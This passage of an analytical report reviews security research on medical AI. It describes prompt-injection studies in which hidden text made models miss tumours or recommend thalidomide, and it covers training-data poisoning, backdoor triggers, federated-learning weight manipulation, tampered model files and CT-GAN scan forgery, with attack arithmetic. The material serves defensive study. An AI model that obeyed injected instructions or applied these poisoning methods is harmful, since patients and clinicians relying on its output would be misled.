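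*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* separates direct injection, in which the user types the instruction, from indirect injection, in which an attacker leaves it in material that the model will read later while working for somebody else. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes indirect injection as a mismatch of authority, since the person who wrote the material had no right to direct the system. That person doesn't have to be present when the attack takes effect.

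Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether hidden instructions could make models overlook cancer. They took 18 images, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscope slides and skin photographs. Each one showed a confirmed and conspicuous tumour. The team put an instruction to report nothing wrong into the accompanying text, into the image itself, or into the image before it. In some versions the writing was tiny or so faint that a person would probably overlook it. Across 594 attacks, all four models missed many more tumours:

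| Model | Tumours missed, no attack | Tumours missed, hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint writing worked about as well as bold writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core. On Claude 3 Opus, the miss rate with faint writing was 14%, lower than with no attack, so the samples were probably too small for fine comparisons. Even without an attack, the models missed between 17% and 41% of obvious tumours, so no hospital should have relied on them for this task. Every image contained a tumour, so the experiment did not test whether an instruction could make a model report cancer in a healthy patient.

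### The Asan study

In December 2025, Lee, Jun and colleagues, a group led from Asan Medical Center in Seoul, published *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* in *JAMA Network Open*. They studied medical advice instead of images, and wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient describes a problem, asks for treatment and then asks whether the treatment is safe. In half of the conversations they added hidden text to the request for treatment. Some of this text used the patient's own details to make a bad treatment sound suitable, and some cited invented guidelines or studies.

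The researchers tested three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran each model through every scenario three times with the attack and three times without it, for a total of 216 conversations. The models made an unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with the attack (94.4%) and in four of the 108 without it. With the attack, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite made one in every conversation, and Claude 3 Haiku made one in 30 of 36.

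The recommendations counted as "unsafe" varied widely in how harmful they were. In five of the 12 scenarios, the attacker promoted red ginseng, for instance to a patient with high blood pressure. At the other extreme, the attacker promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient with nausea. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini recommended it in all six attempts, while Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time at every level of harm, although the paper appears to have swapped its figures for the two most dangerous levels.

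Two turns later, 75 of the 108 attacked conversations (69.4%) still contained the bad advice. Asan Medical Center's announcement, *Most Commercial AI Systems Compromised by Malicious Attacks* (2026), put this above 80% for all three models, but the published figure for Claude 3 Haiku is 38.9%. So that model often corrected itself when the patient asked about safety.

The team then tried the thalidomide scenario on the flagship models of October 2025. This time the attack imitated malicious code in the patient's browser that added hidden instructions to the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. In the remaining run, Claude started to follow the instructions and then corrected itself. None of the three models recommended the drug without the attack. These 15 attacked runs of one scenario show that a flagship model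 could fail badly, but give little indication of how often it would fail across medicine.

In both experiments, the hidden text arrived as part of the patient's own message. This is harder for the model to handle than a suspicious sentence in a referral letter, because the model is supposed to follow the user's requests. No clinician read the answers. The results apply most directly to people who ask a general chatbot for advice, and less directly to a regulated device that a doctor supervises.

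### Later repeats

Some of the researchers behind the cancer study have since run tests with surgical video. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 short clips, with tasks such as spotting a bleed or a needle left behind. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and none was a leading model by the time the study appeared in July 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. False text on the screen throughout the clip lowered its accuracy from 80% to 50%, while that of its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, fell from 74% to 22%. When the text appeared only at the start of the clip, the newer model's accuracy fell less, to 71%, and its answers sometimes included a warning that the text didn't match the video.

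False text could also make models miss real bleeding or report bleeding that was not there. When Zhang and colleagues made the text look like the device information that normally appears on a surgical screen, GPT-o4-mini-high did just as badly as it did with conspicuous text, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was hardly affected. Each of these comparisons used only ten clips.

In the newest of these tests, *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) evaluated an open model, Qwen3.8, and the older Llama 3.3 on 591 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each patient's record included an added passage supporting a randomly chosen wrong answer. Of the questions each model had answered correctly, the passage switched 29% of Qwen's answers and 52% of Llama's to the attacker's choice. Letting several copies of a model discuss the case did not reliably help, because all of them had read the same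 false passage. One such arrangement increased Llama's figure to 61%.

Some of the most effective passages contained no instruction. They read like a note from a team of specialists who had agreed on the wrong diagnosis or treatment. Filters that look for instructions cannot detect such a note, and even with the best existing defence it misled a group of Qwen models 31% of the time. Confusion between instructions and data therefore cannot fully explain why these attacks work. A doctor might also believe a convincing note from a colleague, but when Sakib and colleagues asked a model that had just followed the note to check it separately against the patient's symptoms and test results, the model rejected it 84–89% of the time. The model could detect the medical error, but did not do so when the note was part of the record.

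The newer models seem to resist these attacks better than the older ones, but none resists them reliably. These studies do not show how the strongest commercial models of late 2026 would perform.

### When the model can write orders and records

Hospital staff already use language models heavily to read records. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a tool that searches and summarises them, and reports 74,437 uses for direct patient care, 92.5% of the total. Some users also attached their own documents, such as the entry criteria for a clinical trial. If a passage in a record or an attached document caused such a tool to produce a false summary, the clinician would still have to act on it.

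Developers are now building agents, models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) describes a test in which agents look up information and complete clinical tasks in a simulated record system. *CAREAgent* (2026) presents a research system that generates clinical orders. Such an agent acts with the permissions of the hospital or clinician using it. Someone outside the hospital has no right to order a drug there, but a sentence in a letter they send might cause the agent to order one. This would appear in the hospital's system as a valid order from an authorized account.

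False entries in a record could also outlast the attack. Suppose an agent reads a letter containing a planted sentence about an allergy and includes the allergy in its summary. The next clinician finds it in the hospital's record, with no sign that it came from an outsider, and the next model may copy it again. Clinicians could also spread it, since they already copy old notes into new ones. Deleting the original letter would then not remove the error.

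The likelihood of this can still only be inferred from the question-answering tests. The *CAREAgent* evaluation compares the system's orders with reference orders and checks their medical reasoning, so it measures ordinary mistakes more than deliberate manipulation. Much would depend on whether a clinician has to approve each order. Reading and acting are also not sharply separate, because *Agentic AI in medicine* points out that an agent can influence decisions without placing any orders.

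### Why not just change the record?

Raff and colleagues objected that someone who can alter a scan could more easily alter the patient's record. This is convincing when the attacker has already broken in. An intruder in the hospital's network could delete the CT service's flag or edit the report without computing anything. Whoever controls the link between a heart monitor and its software could send another person's recording. The objection also applies to the main test in the Asan study. Malicious code that can rewrite a patient's message in the browser could probably rewrite the chatbot's reply too, without fooling the model.

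In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues partly explained why an attacker might alter an image slightly rather than replace it. X-rays and retinal photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones and reject a substitute. A slightly altered image would pass this check because it still belongs to the right patient. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) also treats subtle alteration as more feasible, and so more likely, than other ways of tampering with an image. Subtle alteration helps an attacker when an insurer or regulator may examine the image afterwards. It helps less in a busy emergency department where nobody compares the image with earlier ones, and an attacker who can alter the scan might prefer to change it enough to deceive the radiologist too.

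The objection is much weaker against prompt injection, because many people can add to what a model reads without permission to edit the record. Patients write messages, and other clinics send letters and scans. Clusmann and colleagues point out that outside images often reach a hospital on unprotected discs. Any of these senders could already lie in a letter, but the lie would have to convince the doctor who read it. Faint writing in the corner of a scan only has to affect the model's output, and the doctor may never notice it.

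## Changing the model: poisoned training data, hidden triggers and tampered files

Someone who alters a device's model can affect every patient the device examines, whereas an altered scan misleads it about only one. The attacker can do this without going near a hospital. They can put false examples into the training data, use such examples to teach the model a backdoor, or replace the weights or the code that loads them. The manufacturer then distributes the fault to its customers with the model. Hospitals that run the same version of a locked model have identical weights, so reinstalling that version brings the fault back.

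### False examples in the training data

During training, software shows the model an example, measures the error in its answer and changes every weight slightly to reduce that error:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient.

The gradient shows how much the error would rise if a weight became slightly larger. Training applies the same rule to true and false labels. If someone has labelled scans with bleeding as normal, each of those scans moves the weights a little towards missing bleeds. Later examples change the same weights, so the manufacturer can't repair the model by deleting the bad scans. The manufacturer usually has to work out which data are clean and retrain the model on them.

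The people best placed to poison an imaging model's training data are employees, contractors who label scans, and hospitals that supply the scans. They would have to act before or during training. Language models are more exposed because developers collect much of their training text from the public web, in amounts too large for anyone to read.

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that developers often use to train models. The New York University team chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, The Pile mentioned these topics more than 14 million times, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles, replaced genuine text with them in copies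 of The Pile, and trained models on the altered copies.

At first they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text about one of the three fields. The models gave more false information about the targeted topics, and also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that nobody had targeted. The team then reduced the dose to 0.001% of all the training text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, that share is

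100,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 1,000,000 tokens.

This amounted to 2,000 false articles of about 500 tokens each, which cost US$5 to generate. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes the researchers' finding that this much vaccine misinformation "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This could be a relative increase, for example from 100 harmful answers to about 105. It could also mean percentage points, or almost five more harmful answers in every 100 answers, which would be far more serious. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that the harmful answers came in response to adversarial prompts, so the rate for ordinary questions may be lower.

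The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. One likely reason is that a benchmark averages over many subjects. If five of its 1,000 questions were about vaccines, a model that got all five wrong would lose half a percentage point, which looks like normal variation. Neither better prompts nor instruction tuning (further training on examples of good answers) repaired the models.

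The researchers' own proposal was to check the output against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical terms, such as which drug treats which disease. The filter picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up whether the graph supports the claimed relationship. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful content caught, *R*, with the share of alarms that were correct, *P*:

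F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*).

With recall at 0.919, precision comes to about 0.80, so roughly one alarm in five was false. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in practice if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. The filter also doesn't change the model itself, and it can only judge claims that the graph covers.

NYU Langone, the team's hospital, names GPT-4 and Llama 2 among the models that received false text. This seems to be a mistake. For Llama 2, the researchers only estimated what an attack would take, which was 40,000 articles at a cost of less than US$100.

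### Poisoned fine-tuning

Most companies that build a medical product on a language model will fine-tune an existing model rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a much smaller set of examples. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested what happens if those examples are harmful. They took 1,200 hospital discharge notes, had GPT-4 summarise them, and generated a normal and a harmful answer to each of three medical questions. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 of the notes and tested them on the other 200. The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation.

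| Recommendation | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama 3.3 70B, clean | Llama 3.3 70B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Harmful drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

An earlier version of the study, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (2024), covered GPT-4 and Llama 2. The newer models were no more resistant, and Llama 3.3 was more susceptible than its predecessors.

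Yang and colleagues also report that poisoned versions of GPT-4o performed as well as clean ones on three medical benchmarks, but their figures only partly support this. In two of the nine comparisons, the poisoned model did clearly worse, scoring 61.2% against the clean model's 67.7% in one and 69.9% against 73.6% in the other. Both differences are more than three times the standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Still, a hospital would have no clean version of the model for comparison, and it could not detect an attack from a score of 61.2% alone.

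The attack needed far more control over training than Alber's. The models in the benchmark comparison learned only from poisoned examples, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect kept growing until about 75% of the examples were harmful. A dishonest supplier could arrange that by fine-tuning a model and passing on the altered weights, but an anonymous writer on the web could not. The attack used no hidden trigger, so the models gave bad advice to patients generally. The benchmarks missed the change because they tested something else, but a hospital that ran the model on 50 of its own patients and counted the vaccine recommendations would probably notice it.

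Asking a model directly about the facts at risk may not show how much poisoned training data will affect decisions based on its answers. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capital cities. A fixed program then chose a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's yes-or-no answers. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time, but the program's false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

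Decisions also changed in some cases where the model still favored the correct fact. At a lower dose, 63 of the smallest model's decisions switched from the true capital to the false one, and 26 of these involved countries for which it still preferred the true capital when tested on the fact itself. Further training on truthful statements restored the facts but not the decisions that depended on them. The experiment did not test medical knowledge, but a manufacturer that tests its model only on drug facts could similarly miss damage to its treatment plans.

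### Hidden triggers

A backdoor makes the fault much harder to find, because the model fails only when the trigger is present. Suppose a manufacturer trains a model on 10,000 head scans, and an attacker has taken 100 that show bleeding, added a small mark to each and labelled them normal. During training, calling those 100 scans abnormal counts as an error. The model can avoid these errors by learning that the mark means "normal", which adds no errors on the other 9,900 scans. Training reduces total error, so the model tends to learn this rule alongside the real signs of bleeding.

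The manufacturer validates the model by measuring its accuracy on scans kept out of training. If none of these scans has the mark, the model never applies the rule and can score as well as a clean one. Testing on more scans of the same kind hardly helps. If the mark appeared by accident in one scan per million, a test on 10,000 scans would have about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, the marked scan would add one wrong answer to the roughly 300 that a 97% accurate model gives anyway.

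Several research groups have built such backdoors into image models. Abtahi's review, which draws on laboratory studies, reports success rates of 70–95% for 100 to 500 altered images in datasets of 10,000 to a million. Many of those studies used everyday photographs, so the range is less certain for hospital scans. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) uses chest X-rays, some of which the attacker marks and relabels, but they are only 28 by 28 pixels. It also assumes that the defender has the model's internals and the whole training set, but a hospital that buys a device normally has neither.

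An attacker might be able to plant a backdoor by changing only the labels on the training images. A labelling contractor could carry out this "clean-image" attack without permission to edit scans. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) reports that, with existing methods, the model loses more accuracy on ordinary images as the backdoor becomes more reliable. A careful manufacturer might notice the loss, although the paper proposes a method intended to avoid it.

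A backdoor has a big disadvantage for the attacker, who must act once during training and again to put the trigger in the model's input. For a CT scan, the second step is open to Raff's objection that anyone who can alter the scan could more easily change the patient's record. This step is easier with a skin photograph, because the patient could wear the trigger. An attacker could avoid the second step by choosing a trigger that already appears in ordinary images, such as the label that one hospital prints on its scans, but any validation set that included scans from that hospital could then expose the backdoor.

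### Whether larger models need more poison

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which made large models seem safer because an attacker would have to supply more false text as the training set grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and trained the larger ones on proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which consisted of some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

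Models of every size learned from 250 documents to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training text, about a sixth of the share that Alber and colleagues used. The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, where the team taught models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

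It is tempting to conclude that 250 documents could also corrupt a large model's medical advice, but the experiments do not show that. The trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean text, so nothing in the rest of the training data contradicts what the model learns about it. A false claim about vaccines has to compete with a great many true ones. Yang and colleagues also found that their medical tasks needed a higher concentration of poisoned examples than simpler attacks did. And in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which measures how much a model worsens on ordinary text, the damage does depend on the poisoned share, *ε*:

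damage ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*,

where *C* and *a* vary with the model's size and the stage of training. So a fixed number of documents may be enough for a narrow backdoor, while broad damage still depends on how much of the data the attacker controls.

Larger models do not seem safer in either case. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* covers 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and finds the larger ones significantly more susceptible. Yang and colleagues found little difference between small and large versions of Llama 2.

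The attacker still has to get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments posted on public web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Multiplying these gives

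0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13% of attempts. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting.

However, much of the effect may disappear later. When Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, the two largest models they tested kept less than 15% of the effect after instruction tuning. Alber and colleagues found that such tuning did not help, perhaps because they measured false medical claims rather than a preference between two names. Some developers also use a model to rewrite their training text. In tests, this removed gibberish attacks but left about two-thirds of the false claims intact. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but they did not test whether any would survive the full process of turning a raw model into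 a product. These studies cover separate steps, and none follows a planted web comment all the way into a working medical device.

### Federated learning

Some hospitals train a model together without sharing patient records, an arrangement called federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients' records and sends the new weights to a central server, which averages them and returns the result to every hospital. No hospital can inspect another's data, so a dishonest participant, or an intruder at one hospital, can train on false examples without the others seeing them.

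The average should limit what one participant can do, but in its simplest form it does not. Suppose ten hospitals take part, and nine of them send a value of 0.50 for some weight. The attacker wants the shared value to be 0.80, and so sends 3.50:

(9 × 0.50 + 3.50) / 10 = 0.80.

Doing this for every weight replaces the shared model with the attacker's. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) describes this method, along with a version in which several participants each plant part of a trigger, so that none of them uses the whole pattern. According to the paper, backdoors are harder to plant this way than in ordinary training, because the attacker may not know how the server combines the updates or which participants it will choose in each round. A value of 3.50 among nine values of 0.50 is also easy to spot, so a server that caps extreme updates would block the crude version. The research is not specific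 to medicine, but the arithmetic is the same for hospitals. Once the server accepts the altered weights, it sends them to every participant.

### Tampered weights and unsafe files

An attacker can change a model's weights directly instead of interfering with its training. They could do this before release, by breaking into the systems where the manufacturer builds its software, or afterwards, on an update server or a hospital's computer. Chase and colleagues warn that malware introduced during development would be present in every deployed system. A change made on one hospital's computer would affect only that hospital.

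The altered weights can come from a model the attacker has trained or from precise edits to the original. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes an example of such edits called PoisonGPT. Its makers edited selected weights in GPT-J, a freely available language model, to change what it gave as fact about a chosen subject. They posted the result on Hugging Face, a public library of models, to show how people might download it without suspecting anything. A company that built a product on such a file would copy the false facts into its own model.

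The file itself can also be dangerous. Some formats for storing models, including the widely used "pickle" format of the programming language Python, can hold commands as well as the model's numerical weights. Opening such a file may run those commands with all the access of the program that opened it. If the weights are good, no accuracy test would reveal the problem. Formats that store only weights avoid this risk, though the weights could still contain a backdoor.

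Changing the code that loads the model can be harder to detect than changing the weights in the stored file. The altered code could open the approved file and then change some of the weights in memory, so comparing the stored file with the original would show no difference. This is ordinary malware with an unusual target, and it supports the view that AI-enabled devices face ordinary security problems more than the view that they face a new kind of danger.

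### If the manufacturer controls its data and locks its model

A manufacturer can largely prevent strangers on the web from poisoning an image model by training it from scratch on scans it collects itself, having specialists check the labels, and locking the model before release. People with legitimate access to the data could still poison it, such as the insider in Abtahi's scenario or a contractor who changes labels. A second specialist who rereads the scans would catch many false labels, but might miss a few hundred in a very large collection.

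Locking a model stops attackers from feeding it false examples after release but keeps whatever it learned earlier. A locked model with a backdoor will respond to the trigger for as long as that version is in use.

Locking a model helps most against someone who replaces the weights after approval, because the new file will not match the approved version. Even then, comparing the files fails if the attacker has also changed the code that does the comparison. Locking does not protect against a poisoned dataset or a backdoor introduced before approval, because the altered file is then the approved version and passes every check.

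It is weaker still for a product built on a foundation model, because the manufacturer can check only its own fine-tuning examples. If such a product later gives strange answers, the hospital may also misidentify the cause. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that people can mistake a fault introduced before release for an attack on the running system.

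However, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review from August 2026, describes prompt injection as often more pressing than poisoning for language-model tools that look up documents or act as agents. This seems right because an attacker can try a new letter or web page every day but may have to wait months for a developer to train a new model. The comparison does not apply to the image classifiers that make up most of the FDA's list, because they do not follow written instructions.

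## Whether clinicians notice a wrong output

A poisoned model or an altered scan does little damage if the doctor who receives the result recognises that it is wrong. Most AI-enabled devices depend on this, because they advise a clinician, who makes the decision. How well it works depends partly on whether the error shows the clinician something false, which they can examine and reject, or omits something, which leaves them nothing to examine.

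### Three errors and what the clinician sees

In a false finding, the device marks a tumour or a bleed that isn't there. This is the easiest error to notice because it directs the radiologist to the part of the scan that shows the mark is wrong.

When the device misses a finding, it shows nothing, so the radiologist will discover the error only by reading the whole scan as carefully as if there were no device. How many radiologists read the scan this way depends on how the hospital uses the AI. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three arrangements for breast screening, in which the AI replaces one of two radiologists, sorts examinations by expected risk, or advises a radiologist during the reading. When the AI replaces a radiologist, one human reader remains to catch a miss instead of two.

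The third error is a wrong priority in the reading queue. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) explains that radiologists using triage software read all the flagged scans before any of the unflagged ones. Suppose a patient with a bleed is fifth in line and each scan takes six minutes. Without the software, the radiologist reaches this patient after 24 minutes. If the software misses the bleed and flags six scans further back, ten scans are now ahead, and the wait is an hour. Nothing on the screen is false during that hour. The radiologist may notice the missing flag on finding the bleed, but only after the delay.

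A wrong priority can also lead to a missed finding. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) reminded doctors that software for one type of stroke only prioritizes scans. It does not diagnose the stroke or remove any scan from the queue. The agency had information suggesting that some users did not know this. A doctor who treats a missing flag as a negative result may not look for the stroke.

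### CT-GAN, which forges the scan itself

Human review helps least when an attacker alters a scan so convincingly that the radiologist is misled by the same false image that the device analyses. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that adds lung tumours to CT scans or removes them. It uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of models trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Whenever the discriminator succeeds, training adjusts the generator to make its images more convincing.

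The software cuts a small cube out of the scan and blanks its centre, and a generator fills only that gap, matching the surrounding tissue. A generator trained on tumours at least 10 mm across fills the gap with a tumour, while one trained on harmless nodules under 3 mm fills it with tissue that looks healthy. The software then adds noise similar to the scanner's and puts the cube back. The training scans came from a public collection of 888. Once built, the software runs without a human operator.

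The team tested a hospital's radiology department, with its permission, to find out whether an attacker could reach real scans. They waited at night until the cleaners opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner and the hospital network. The computer was able to intercept a scan of a medical dummy because the images crossed the network unencrypted. The company that supplied the hospital's image archive had more than 2,000 installations. It told the researchers that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was not common practice.

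The reading test was a separate experiment on public scans. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, read 80 scans without knowing that 60 of them were forgeries. An AI model that had won a US$1 million lung cancer competition analyzed the same scans.

| Scans | Wrong readings by radiologists | Wrong readings by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
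| Tumours removed | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |
| Unaltered | 1 of 60 | 0 of 20 |

These counts come from the detailed results. Elsewhere the paper gives 94% for removed tumours and describes the AI as completely fooled. The radiologists agreed that about a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and all needed some follow-up. Only one radiologist noticed anything odd, which was some noise where a tumour had been.

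Mirsky and colleagues then explained the attack and asked the radiologists to identify forgeries among 20 more scans. They still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with removed ones according to the paper's introduction, or 70% and 90% according to its results section. Both pairs of figures come from very few readings, because there were only five scans of each type and three readers. The warning seems to have helped mainly with added tumours, perhaps because a removed tumour leaves nothing to examine. The radiologists also often mistook genuine tissue for forgery and had little confidence in their answers, so they might hesitate to report a suspicion in practice.

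A warning helped more when the whole image was synthetic. In a 2025 study by Tordjman and colleagues, summarised in *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, 17 radiologists spotted 41% of synthetic chest X-rays without prompting and 75% once they knew that some were synthetic.

CT-GAN is often a poor example for the new-danger view. It fooled radiologists almost as often as it fooled the AI reader, so a hospital with no AI-enabled devices would be about as exposed. The added danger came from the attacker's use of a generative model, which made the forgeries convincing. When the team tried a simpler automatic method, pasting saved images of tumours into scans, a radiologist recognised all ten forgeries. The attack gained access through an unencrypted network, as the ordinary-security view would predict.

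The experiment also shows a limit of human review. A radiologist can still see a tumour that an adversarial input has hidden from the model, but a forged scan misleads both the radiologist and the model. Their agreement on a forged scan is therefore not evidence that the finding is right.

### When the scan is true and the advice is wrong

With an adversarial input or a backdoor, the radiologist sees the true scan alongside a false answer. Experiments on automation bias recreate this situation by giving people reading scans deliberately wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were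 wrong.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment. Twenty trainee radiologists read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or another scan. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was either reasonable or far off. The table shows the share of correct answers in both experiments.

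| Readers | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Written cases, early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Written cases, advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but by different amounts. Very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the advice was wrong, while advanced trainees in the other experiment hardly changed their decisions. The written descriptions may explain some of this difference, since they already named the important features. For cancers that the AI rated as low risk, early-stage trainees' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, while advanced trainees' accuracy rose from 88% to 96%, probably by chance.

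The mammogram figures also overstate the harm from wrong advice. Every participant received a suggestion for every image, so the gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* also notes that the system was simulated, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice presented as coming from AI rather than to a product in use.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, avoided both problems. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial product that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. The product itself had raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans. Without the AI, inexperienced readers were certain that the flagged spot was not an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they were certain in only seven,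 and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of nine. The number of certain readings fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

Other studies that compare readers with their own unaided judgement also find smaller effects than the mammogram experiment. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback on X-rays lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and later with AI. In about 7% of cases, a correct estimate became wrong after bad advice. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

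A reader can also move part of the way towards a wrong number without accepting it. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 70% and settles on 55%, the AI's estimate has a weight of 0.5, because the pathologist moved 15 of the 30 percentage points toward it. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's number had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. An attacker who altered the AI's number could therefore change the final estimate even if every pathologist thought that number was too high.

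Doctors would have made some of these errors without the AI's advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 29 of 51 cases (57%) when they could see its suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. People and models seem to find some of the same cases hard. But an attacker can make a model fail on easy cases, where an unaided doctor would have been right, so this comparison is less reassuring about attacks than about ordinary errors.

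*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which includes a randomised trial, reports the most favourable result. Adopting a wrong AI answer led to harm in only 12 of 5,264 readings with AI, or 0.2%. However, the model was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so about one wrong answer in ten led to harm. If an attack made the model wrong in half of all cases and readers still adopted one error in ten, harm would occur in about 5% of readings, though readers would probably soon stop trusting the model.

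Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a chatbot's answers. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other after statistical adjustment. If both groups scored equally on the three cases with unaltered recommendations, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

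A specific warning may work better than a general one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doctors scored significantly higher when each recommendation came with a rating of its accuracy from three other language models. Such ratings would help against an attack only if the attacker had not distorted them too.

Automation bias may have less to do with machines than its name implies. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice written by people and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate regardless of its label. In another experiment, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra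 work. A radiologist can dismiss a false mark at a glance, but checking for a missed tumour means reading the whole scan.

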